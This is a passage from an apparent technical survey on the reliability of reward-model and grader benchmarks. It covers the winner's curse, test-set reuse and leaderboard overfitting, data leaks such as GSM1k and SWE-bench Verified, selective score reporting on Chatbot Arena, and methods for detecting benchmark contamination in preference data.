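Independence is the least realistic of the assumptions. All the graders are scored on the same items, so an easy set of items raises every score. Hu and Tang split each candidate's error into a shared part and a part specific to that candidate. Only the specific part affects which candidate wins, so the more the graders' errors overlap, the smaller the winner's curse.

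In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) measured this overlap for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If they had erred independently, the figure would have been 62%. This implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which leaves about 40% of the error variance specific to each model. If 166 equally good graders overlapped as much, the winner's lucky lead would fall from 2.5 points to about 1.6.

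Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for graders, but a high overlap is plausible because many of the top models on the original RewardBench shared a base model or training data.

Overlap also makes it easier to compare two graders. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't show which is better, so the noise in the comparison comes only from items on which they differ. With a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference between the top two graders on RewardBench 2 would be about 1 point instead of 1.5. Their 2-point gap would then be stronger evidence that the first is better, although a user who tests the gap only after seeing which grader came first still needs to allow for selection. Calculating the real figure requires each grader's result on every item, which a table of averages doesn't provide.

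### Estimates from real leaderboards

When item-level results are available, a user can estimate the curse without assuming independence. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, do this by resampling. From SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task test of AI coding systems, they drew 5,000 random samples of about 270 tasks each, with replacement, and ranked the systems again on each sample. They recorded how far each sample's winner scored above its own score on the full test, averaged this excess across the samples, and scaled it down to the noise level of the full test. Each sample includes every system's results on the same tasks, so the method preserves the overlap between systems.

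They applied this to 14 benchmarks, none of which ranks graders. The estimated overstatement of the winner's score ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 tasks to 3.86 points on one with 50, and it exceeded 1 point on half of the benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, with an estimated overstatement of 0.9 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement.

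The formula for equally good, independent candidates would have given about 4.9 points for the 173 systems on that leaderboard. The estimate is much lower because most of the systems were clearly worse than the leaders and their errors overlap. The formula is therefore best read as an upper limit when a user knows only the number of graders and items.

Shrinking scores toward the mean can also correct too little. Xu and colleagues ran a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified in which every system's true score was known. The winner's measured score was on average 1.41 points too high. Resampling reduced this bias to 0.21 points. A standard shrinkage method, which estimates the spread of true scores from the whole leaderboard, reduced it only to 1.10 points, a 22% reduction. This is probably because weak systems make the estimated spread very wide, so the method treats the leader's advantage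 as almost entirely real, even though the leader competes mainly with a few close rivals whose true scores differ much less.

Including many poor graders can likewise make the overstatement look too small. If they raise the true standard deviation to 8 points, the formula above gives an overstatement of only 0.3 points for the best of 166. A better estimate uses the spread among serious contenders for $s_G$ and counts only those contenders in $K$.

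### When earlier scores guide later choices

The calculations so far assume that the test had no influence on which graders took it. For $K$ graders fixed in advance, a standard argument limits how wrong any of their scores can be. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it for machine learning competitions. Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of one score being off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Adding up this probability over all $K$ graders gives

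$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2K e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt{\ln(40K)/(2n)}$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{\log K/n}$. For 166 graders and 1,865 items, the limit is 4.9 points. A hundred times as many graders would raise it only to 6.0 points.

The argument fails for a builder who looks at a score, changes the grader and tests again, because each new grader depends on the test items through the earlier scores. Repairing it requires counting every grader the builder might have tested, including those that different scores would have led to. Mania and colleagues explain that accuracy on $n$ items can take only $n+1$ values, so a builder following a fixed procedure could ask for at most $(n+1)^{K-1}$ different tests over $K$ rounds. Replacing $\log K$ with the logarithm of this number, $(K-1)\log(n+1)$,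 gives an error of order $\sqrt{K/n}$, apart from a factor that depends on $\log n$. Ten times as many rounds can roughly triple the error.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that reaches this rate. A competition hides $n$ yes-or-no labels and reports the accuracy of each submission. The attacker knows nothing about the task and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit $K$ lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
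3. For each item, take the majority vote of the lists that remain.

Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average. These advantages are tiny, but they all favor the correct labels, so a majority vote adds them up while the random parts tend to cancel. On a two-choice test with 1,865 items, the expected results are roughly these:

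| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote of the lucky ones | Either one on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 53% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,660 | 54% | 70% | 50% |

Extra submissions raise the top score only a little if you pick the best one, but a lot if you combine those that scored well by chance. Blum and Hardt tested this combining attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which the leaderboard used for scoring. As submissions accumulated, the leaderboard score became strongly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

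The attack matters because honest work can resemble it, even though no serious builder submits random guesses and anyone who wants to cheat on a public grader benchmark can read the labels. Mania and colleagues compare it to selective ensembling, which for graders would mean training many reward models, keeping those that score well on the benchmark and combining them. The builder would see only total scores and might not realize that the combination contained information about the test set.

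The worst case is unlikely for several reasons. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. RewardBench 2's four-way items should therefore be harder to overfit than pairs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, their best attack started from a good model and gained only about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. Builders also tend to use a benchmark in ways that reveal less about the test set than the attack does. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks only whether a new version clearly beats the previous best learns little about the test set. Replication studies on ImageNet found little or no overfitting of this kind.

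### The winner's curse in prompt search

Two 2026 papers measured the curse in systems that search for better prompts. A developer might tune an LLM judge in much the same way, because its behavior depends heavily on its prompt, but neither paper's experiments involved tuning graders.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts for 11 open-weight models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They used two search methods and four budgets, then compared ways of reporting the result. The usual way is to report the winning prompt's score on the items used to select it. Their alternative, SIREN, freezes the shortlist of prompts when the search ends, then splits a separate pool of items in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to weight the prompts and the other half to score the weighted mix. It averages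 the ten scores and calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items.

The usual method overestimated the paper's reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. The usual method correctly identified whether the tuned system beat the untuned one in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN did so in 167.

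These figures exaggerate the winner's curse because the reference value is the expected score of SIREN's own weighted mix, in which a prompt that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and some of the gap arises because the best prompt really is better than average. The paper acknowledges that the gap can include such differences.

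Another method in the same comparison gives a fairer estimate by picking a single winner on one half of the items, scoring it on the other half, and averaging over ten splits. The usual method gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this one in all four combinations of subject and search method. That gap probably overstates the bias slightly, since a winner chosen on only half the items tends to be a little worse. Still, a bias of just under a point is large enough to reverse a close comparison.

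Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, scored them on the same small selection set, and kept the best if it beat the current one. They measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 items. Their pre-registered main study used Qwen models on question classification (TREC), banking query classification, and grade-school math.

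The final score was 13 to 20 points above real accuracy with 16 selection items, but only 1 to 5 points above with 256. The larger selection set also produced better instructions on TREC, where one model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but no clear improvement in math.

These gaps are large, but much smaller than the worst case for adaptive reuse. A full loop tests about 80 candidates. Choosing the best of 80 equally good, independent candidates on 16 items would inflate the score by about 24 points at 80% accuracy, even with no adaptivity. Hu and Tang suggest that inflation may stay lower in the loop because once a version gets a lucky score, later versions must beat that score to replace it. The data fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate it.

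The formula from the start of this section, extended to allow for shared errors and for keeping only versions that appear to improve, predicted the early overstatement well on average. For first-round changes on 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points, and the observed value was 9.1. It was less accurate for individual tasks, predicting 5.9 points on one where the observed value was 1.9, and 7.0 on another where it was 12.9. This kind of calculation can therefore give the rough size of the overstatement, but not an exact correction for a particular grader.

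GEPA, a published prompt optimizer, had the same problem. With 16 validation items, its own scores rose by 18.8 points on the banking task, while the real improvement was 1.2 points. Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't help over whole runs. For instance, choosing a version on half of the selection set and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the simple loop, a difference that could be due to chance.

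Using a separate set of items for reporting did help. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items not used in selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. RewardBench 2's three smallest domains have fewer than 200 items each, so a builder who tuned a judge's prompt on any of them would be using a test in the size range where these loops still showed substantial inflation.

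### Errors that more items do not remove

Sampling noise shrinks as a test grows. Halving the winner's curse among close rivals takes about four times as many items, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues calculate. But $G_i$ is accuracy on the kind of items the benchmark contains, and a user cares about how well the grader works in a particular application. Let $U_i$ be its usefulness there, on the same scale, and $D_i$ the systematic mismatch between the two:

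$$M_i = U_i + D_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Picking the highest $M_i$ selects for all three terms. A grader can have a high $D_i$ because it does well on prompts the user will never send, or because it shares a bias with the benchmark's labels.

Suppose usefulness and mismatch are independent and each have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 166 graders on 1,865 items would then look about 4.4 points more useful than it is. With four times as many items, the overstatement would fall only to 3.9, and with unlimited items it would still be 3.8. Most of the error in this example comes from the mismatch between what the benchmark tests and what makes a grader useful, so paying for more of the same items would gain little.

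A private test may not solve this either. If its items come from the same source as the public ones, it will expose overfitting to the public items but have the same mismatch. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues also note that the winner's curse persists on private benchmarks because it arises from sampling noise.

Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with high RewardBench 2 scores did little to improve a policy in reinforcement learning when they were built on a different base model from the policy's. The benchmark scores each grader without reference to any policy, so adding more items would not reveal this mismatch.

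## How much overfitting to expect: the record of other public leaderboards

Other areas of machine learning have used public leaderboards for much longer than AI grading has. Researchers have checked several of those leaderboards against fresh data, and the results give a starting estimate of how much overfitting to expect on a grader benchmark. Repeated use of the same test did little harm in image recognition and machine learning competitions. Leaked test questions and selective reporting appear to have done more harm.

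### Reusing the same test for years

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had tuned against for almost ten years. It took new images from the original sources and followed the original labeling instructions, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. It then ran classifiers from a decade of research on the old and new tests.

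They split the difference between a classifier's old and new error rates into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new tests, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates on the full populations of images that the two tests sample. The first part is overfitting to the old test, the second is any difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is sampling luck, which is at most about 1 point either way for 10,000 images. We can't separate overfitting from difficulty using one classifier's results. But if years of tuning had caused overfitting, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most tuning.

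Models scored 3 to 15 points lower on a new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on a new ImageNet test set, but their ranking hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

| Test | Classifier | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
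| CIFAR-10 | Best | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Older method (random features) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Best | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |

The last column converts each accuracy into a position on a normal curve and shows how far that position moved. This measure follows from a simple model that Recht and colleagues suggest, in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by the same amount, although they lost very different numbers of points. Images that were harder for every classifier would therefore explain both drops, with no extra overfitting in the newer one. On ImageNet, the best classifier moved slightly further than AlexNet. The difference equals about 1.5 points, and either mild overfitting or a different mix of difficulties could explain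 it.

Small choices about which images to include were enough to make the test harder. Crowd workers marked whether each candidate image for ImageNet showed the stated object. Recht and colleagues matched their main new test set to the original in how often workers selected its images, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower on average. When they instead used the images that workers selected most often, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Both new sets had correct labels and came from the same source.

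This experiment does not rule out that reuse inflated every classifier's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Data from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, help to test this possibility. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. A random split makes the two parts equally difficult, so a systematic gap between the public and private scores points to overfitting.

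*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were usually very close, even though the busiest competition had 35,247 submissions. The top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public test, had public scores about 1 point too high in one of the four busiest competitions and about 1 point too low in another.

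Five of the 34 competitions had larger average gaps. One had a split that wasn't truly random, another used recordings from only seven people, a third had a public test set of 90 examples, and the other two had private test sets of 209 and 100 examples. The team suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, but said a firm recommendation would need broader research. They also found more large gaps than chance alone should produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, though its effect was small.

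*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is less reassuring. It describes public leaderboards as easy to overfit and cites the M5 Forecasting competition as a case where public and private results differed drastically. However, it selected some of its examples for having the largest gaps, so they don't show how common the problem is. The earlier study also didn't cover forecasting competitions like M5.

### Why reuse did so little damage

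The main explanation is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models are both right or both wrong on 97% of the test items, their scores can't differ by more than 3 points. Mania and colleagues found 85% agreement among ImageNet classifiers. They also found that the 20 highest-scoring candidates in an automated search for CIFAR-10 network designs agreed on 97.6% of the images on average. A search like this may test thousands of candidates, but because they are nearly the same model, there are few chances for a lucky score.

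Large test sets also help. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, which according to Mania and colleagues is enough to measure 257,397 classifiers to within 1 percentage point of their true accuracy, with 95% probability, if researchers choose the classifiers in advance. Allowing for similarity among the classifiers raises that number about fourfold.

Researchers' habits may also limit overfitting. Builders who keep only clear improvements learn less about a test set than the theory of test-set reuse allows for. Recht and colleagues add that image-recognition researchers used similar methods on a fixed training set, which limited the range of models they could produce. Recht and colleagues couldn't tell from their experiments which of these explanations matters most.

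### When the test questions leak

Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, which may include benchmark questions and answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by rebuilding GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

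The researchers took more care than usual to match the difficulty of the original:

- They matched the estimated number of solution steps and the size of the answers.
- They showed people four old problems and one new one, and asked them to pick out the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, and guessing would give 20%.
- They gave people 15 minutes to solve problems from each set. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was not harder and may have been slightly easier.
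- They ran two language models from before GSM8K's release, which did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Unlike on ImageNet, the losses depended on who had built the model. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing. Uneven losses matter more than equal losses to someone choosing a model, because they can change the ranking.

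Memorization seems to explain part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Overfitted models could still do math. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues also tested several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models, and many of them did much worse on the new problems, so it is risky to choose a grader from an unfamiliar builder because of its rank.

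SWE-bench Verified, a more recent case, contains 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system solves a task if its code passes the project's tests. OpenAI helped popularize SWE-bench by releasing this cleaned-up version in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

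One reason was bad tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Near that level, a system could gain many of its remaining points only by guessing hidden requirements or already knowing them.

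The other reason was that models had already seen some of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so after seeing only the task's ID number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The evidence for exposure is strong, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points it added to scores. That would require new tasks of matched difficulty, as in GSM1k.

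Others have also found problems with the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" and gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of its tasks contain errors. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review AI-written code that had passed the tests, and reported that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes. Newer benchmarks are not necessarily better. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a few months later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

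### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also get a misleading score without any leak or tuning, by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes. The study covered 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies could test several private versions at once and choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

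The winner's curse formula implies that if all 27 versions were equally good, the top scorer would, on average, score about two standard errors above its true level. Similarity between versions reduces this inflation less than it would on a fixed test, because each version faces different prompts and voters, so even nearly identical versions can score differently by luck. Unlike on a fixed test, however, new votes can gradually correct a lucky score if the same version stays on the leaderboard.

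Access to data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on Arena data can therefore greatly improve results on similar prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether the model improved on other tasks, or whether any company gained this much on the Arena.

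The Arena's organizers publicly disputed the paper. The paper's lead institution, Cohere, competes on the leaderboard and had complained to the organizers about how rarely its model appeared. Singh and colleagues disclose this, and accept that private testing has legitimate uses. The case for publishing every score doesn't depend on their estimates, because the winner's curse applies whether or not those estimates are right.

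### How quickly benchmarks lose their usefulness

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for patterns across 60 language model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models, $s_1 - s_5$, with the expected noise in that gap:

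$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}_\Delta}\right)^2\right], \qquad \mathrm{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

A value near 1 means the top five are almost tied. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

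These figures depend heavily on how the formula handles the number of items, $n$. An ordinary standard error would divide by $n$, but the index divides by $\sqrt{n}$ to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, so it treats a test of 1,865 items as if it had 43. If the top five graders on such a test ranged from 77.5% to 82.5%, the index would be 0.71, or "high saturation", even though the gap is almost four ordinary standard errors. When the researchers used $n$ instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

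Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger tests were less saturated. This is partly because the index assumes less noise on larger tests, so the same gap gives a lower value. They found that private tests saturate as much as public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 tests were private. Repeated use can still make a private test less reliable. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

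Saturation makes rank a poor basis for choosing between the leading models, though it doesn't prove overfitting, because models can also bunch together after mastering a task. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took eight nearly tied models on GSM8K and had an LLM judge compare every pair of their answers. The resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.57 with the ranking by benchmark score. The judge may be biased, so its ranking is not necessarily right, but its comparisons clearly gave little support to the order of the official scores.

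### How far the record applies to graders

Test size is the main reason these reassuring results don't apply well to grader benchmarks. Most have far fewer than the 10,000 examples that Roelofs and colleagues suggested. PPE's human votes and RMB are exceptions, although size doesn't correct noisy or biased labels. On RewardBench 2, a grader with a true accuracy of 80% has about a 28% chance of scoring more than a percentage point above or below that, whereas ImageNet's test set could measure hundreds of thousands of classifiers to within a point.

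Public labels are a smaller problem than they may seem. Researchers could download the labels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet too, and those rankings held up, probably because everyone trained on the same separate set of images. Grader builders have no common training set. They start from language models trained on internet text and often combine preference datasets from many sources, so GSM1k and SWE-bench Verified are closer precedents than ImageNet.

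Public labels make selective reporting easy. Meta needed the Arena's cooperation to test 27 versions, but anyone can run a downloadable grader benchmark thousands of times and publish only the best result. Kaggle limited this by hiding the labels and setting aside private data for the final ranking.

Competing graders are probably similar to one another too, because many of the leading ones share a base model or training data. The small number of possible answers per item doesn't seem to be a serious weakness, although in theory it makes a test easier to overfit. Forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure normally applied to yes-or-no questions, and they also showed little overfitting apart from a few outliers.

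As a rough starting estimate, luck and ordinary tuning might add a point or two to the top score on a benchmark of about 2,000 items. The GSM1k results justify allowing for several more points if nobody has checked the grader's training data. Neither figure covers the drop that can occur because the new cases are harder. That drop exceeded 10 points on ImageNet with no clear sign of overfitting, so a lower score on a new grader benchmark doesn't show that builders overfitted the old one. A change in the ranking would be stronger evidence of overfitting, especially if graders from particular builders lost the most points.

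None of these precedents covers what happens after a user picks a grader for training. An image classifier's rare errors stay rare if it keeps seeing ordinary images, but a policy's training favors whatever responses its grader overrates. Suppose a grader gives an undeserved top score to 1% of a policy's responses. This might lower its benchmark score by only about a point, but 63% of best-of-100 draws would include at least one such response, and the grader would choose it. The ImageNet and Kaggle results suggest that the ranking of graders may stay the same on new examples of the same kind, but they don't show whether it would stay the same on outputs that a policy has learned to produce because the grader scores them highly.

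## Checking whether benchmark data reached the grader's training set

Leaked questions harmed GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified more than years of reuse harmed ImageNet, so an auditor should look for leaks before trusting a grader's score. Sometimes only part of a grader benchmark leaks. A prompt alone contains little information about which response the grader should prefer, but a complete item includes the answer.

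### Matching word sequences

The simplest check is to search for runs of words that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. The auditor sets a minimum length, usually between 7 and 13 words, and flags any training example that shares a run of at least that length with a benchmark item. For the second series of Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues removed every preference pair that shared a 13-word run with the opening prompt of an item in any of their test benchmarks.

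A shorter minimum match length catches more copies but also raises more false alarms. "What is the sum of all positive integers" is eight words long and could begin many unrelated math problems. Even with a 13-word minimum, about 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms in the judgment of Liu and colleagues.

Word matching misses most rewording and nearly all translation. NVIDIA tested this in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), its report on two language models. The team altered every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of AI agents, in 13 ways, from adding stray characters to translating the text. Word matching linked only 26.3% of the altered questions to their originals.

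### Searching for paraphrases

Auditors usually search for paraphrases in two steps. They first use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and retrieve the training examples closest to each benchmark item. They then use an LLM judge to check whether each retrieved example reveals the benchmark question.

In NVIDIA's test, embeddings alone found 61.2% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and the judge alone found 87.5%. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions from two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage that the three methods found together. GPQA Diamond is a set of short, difficult science questions.

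| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| More general version of the problem | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted at random | 67.1 | 55.3 |

Some of the missed questions had changed so much that they no longer identified the original, so these figures slightly understate how well the methods work.

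NVIDIA also ran the search on its real training data. It found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500 and for 1,254 questions in MMLU-Pro. Some of the math problems had been translated into Chinese and changed to ask for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. These leaks could affect graders too, because PPE draws on MATH and MMLU-Pro, and JudgeBench takes its knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro. NVIDIA checked 30 benchmarks, but not RewardBench, RM-Bench or JudgeBench.

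Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, for examples that would teach a model to solve a particular test problem. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. They then applied filters that several AI developers have described to these confirmed matches, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. However, their broad definition of a match included more general problems with the same solution, which some people would consider legitimate practice material.

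The same study found that a leak can raise scores on items that did not leak. The researchers trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When reworded items made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they had estimated for real data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Rescoring a model on only the unleaked items may therefore not fully correct its score. The experiment trained models to solve problems, and nobody seems to have repeated it with graders.

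Paraphrase searches can also miss leaked data, because the judge checks only the pairs selected by methods that use less compute. NVIDIA's version compares only problem statements, so it would not find leaked responses, which matter more for a grader. Above all, both word matching and paraphrase search require access to the training data.

Release dates offer some protection when the training data are unavailable. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used only benchmarks released at most one month before its base model, which makes it less likely that the base model had seen them. This does not protect against leaks in preference data that a builder collects later, and a new benchmark may contain old prompts.

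### Removing an artifact

An auditor who can't see the training data can change the benchmark instead. The auditor looks for an artifact, a feature that is typical of the benchmark but irrelevant to which response is better, then removes it and scores the grader again. A large drop in the score suggests that the grader learned to rely on the artifact.

The edit may also make the items harder for every grader, so the auditor needs to test several other graders for comparison, ideally including one older than the benchmark. This method misses leaks in benchmarks with no obvious artifact, and it misses graders that memorized the content rather than the format. It also can't show where a grader learned the artifact, because other datasets may contain the same one.

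### Skywork's 80K preference set

In September 2024, Skywork AI released a set of about 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on it. The larger model took first place on RewardBench. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, compared the set's prompts with the benchmark's. A search for shared runs of 7 to 13 words found 673 matches.

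| RewardBench section | Matches by subset | Total | Share of section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Math 233; code in Rust 53, JavaScript 50, Java 50, Python 50, Go 50, C++ 44 | 530 | 37% |
| Safety | Dangerous requests 32, offensive requests 31, XSTest 2 | 65 | 9% |
| Chat Hard | LLMBar 36, MT-Bench 5 | 41 | 9% |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 32, MT-Bench 5 | 37 | 10% |

Some of the matches were obvious copies, such as a long prompt proposing a game of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Others may be false alarms, especially in math, where seven-word phrases recur often. The code matches probably involve only about 50 different problems, because RewardBench presents the same problems in six programming languages.

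Lambert traced the overlap to Magpie Ultra, a public dataset that Skywork had mixed into its own. Its creators used the Magpie method, giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template so that it would fill in a plausible user request. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the overlapping prompts, so the model could reproduce them when asked to invent a request, but said their exact origin needed more investigation. Contamination could pass from Meta's training data to Llama, then to Magpie Ultra and Skywork's reward models, without anyone deliberately copying RewardBench.

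Some of the overlap may also exist because the benchmark reused training data. Some of its LLMBar prompts came from Alpaca, a popular training dataset, so a builder who used Alpaca could train on benchmark prompts without taking data from any benchmark.

Lambert added a flag to the RewardBench leaderboard for models known to have trained on the Skywork set, and released a copy of the set with all the matching examples removed. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs in its own cleaned version, v0.2. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* calls the resulting RewardBench score decontaminated, but this is too strong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that the company removed matches only from Magpie Ultra. That eliminated 92% of the flagged training examples, but 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match in the remaining data. They considered this overlap minor and probably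 harmless.

Beyond Skywork, the same script found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in Preference 700K and 381 in Nectar, two datasets that many builders of leaderboard models had used.

### How much the overlap mattered

Skywork retrained both reward models on v0.2 with the same settings. The RewardBench scores below come from its 2024 paper, and the other scores come from its later survey of reward models.

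| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning only | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.1 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| PPE, human votes | 62.1 | 62.2 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.3 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 |
| RMB | 69.2 | 66.6 | 69.5 | 69.4 |
| RM-Bench | 71.8 | 64.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
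| JudgeBench | 62.0 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 |

Both models' RewardBench scores rose slightly after cleaning. If the leaked prompts had inflated the scores, cleaning should have lowered them, especially in Reasoning, which had most of the matches. Skywork also tried removing every matching pair, including those outside Magpie Ultra, and reported nearly identical results but gave no figures.

Training directly on test data has a much larger effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than one trained on 15,000 clean examples. The effect was probably smaller for Skywork because its data contained RewardBench prompts but not the benchmark's answers. Llama generated new responses to the prompts, and another reward model, ArmoRM, ranked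 them.

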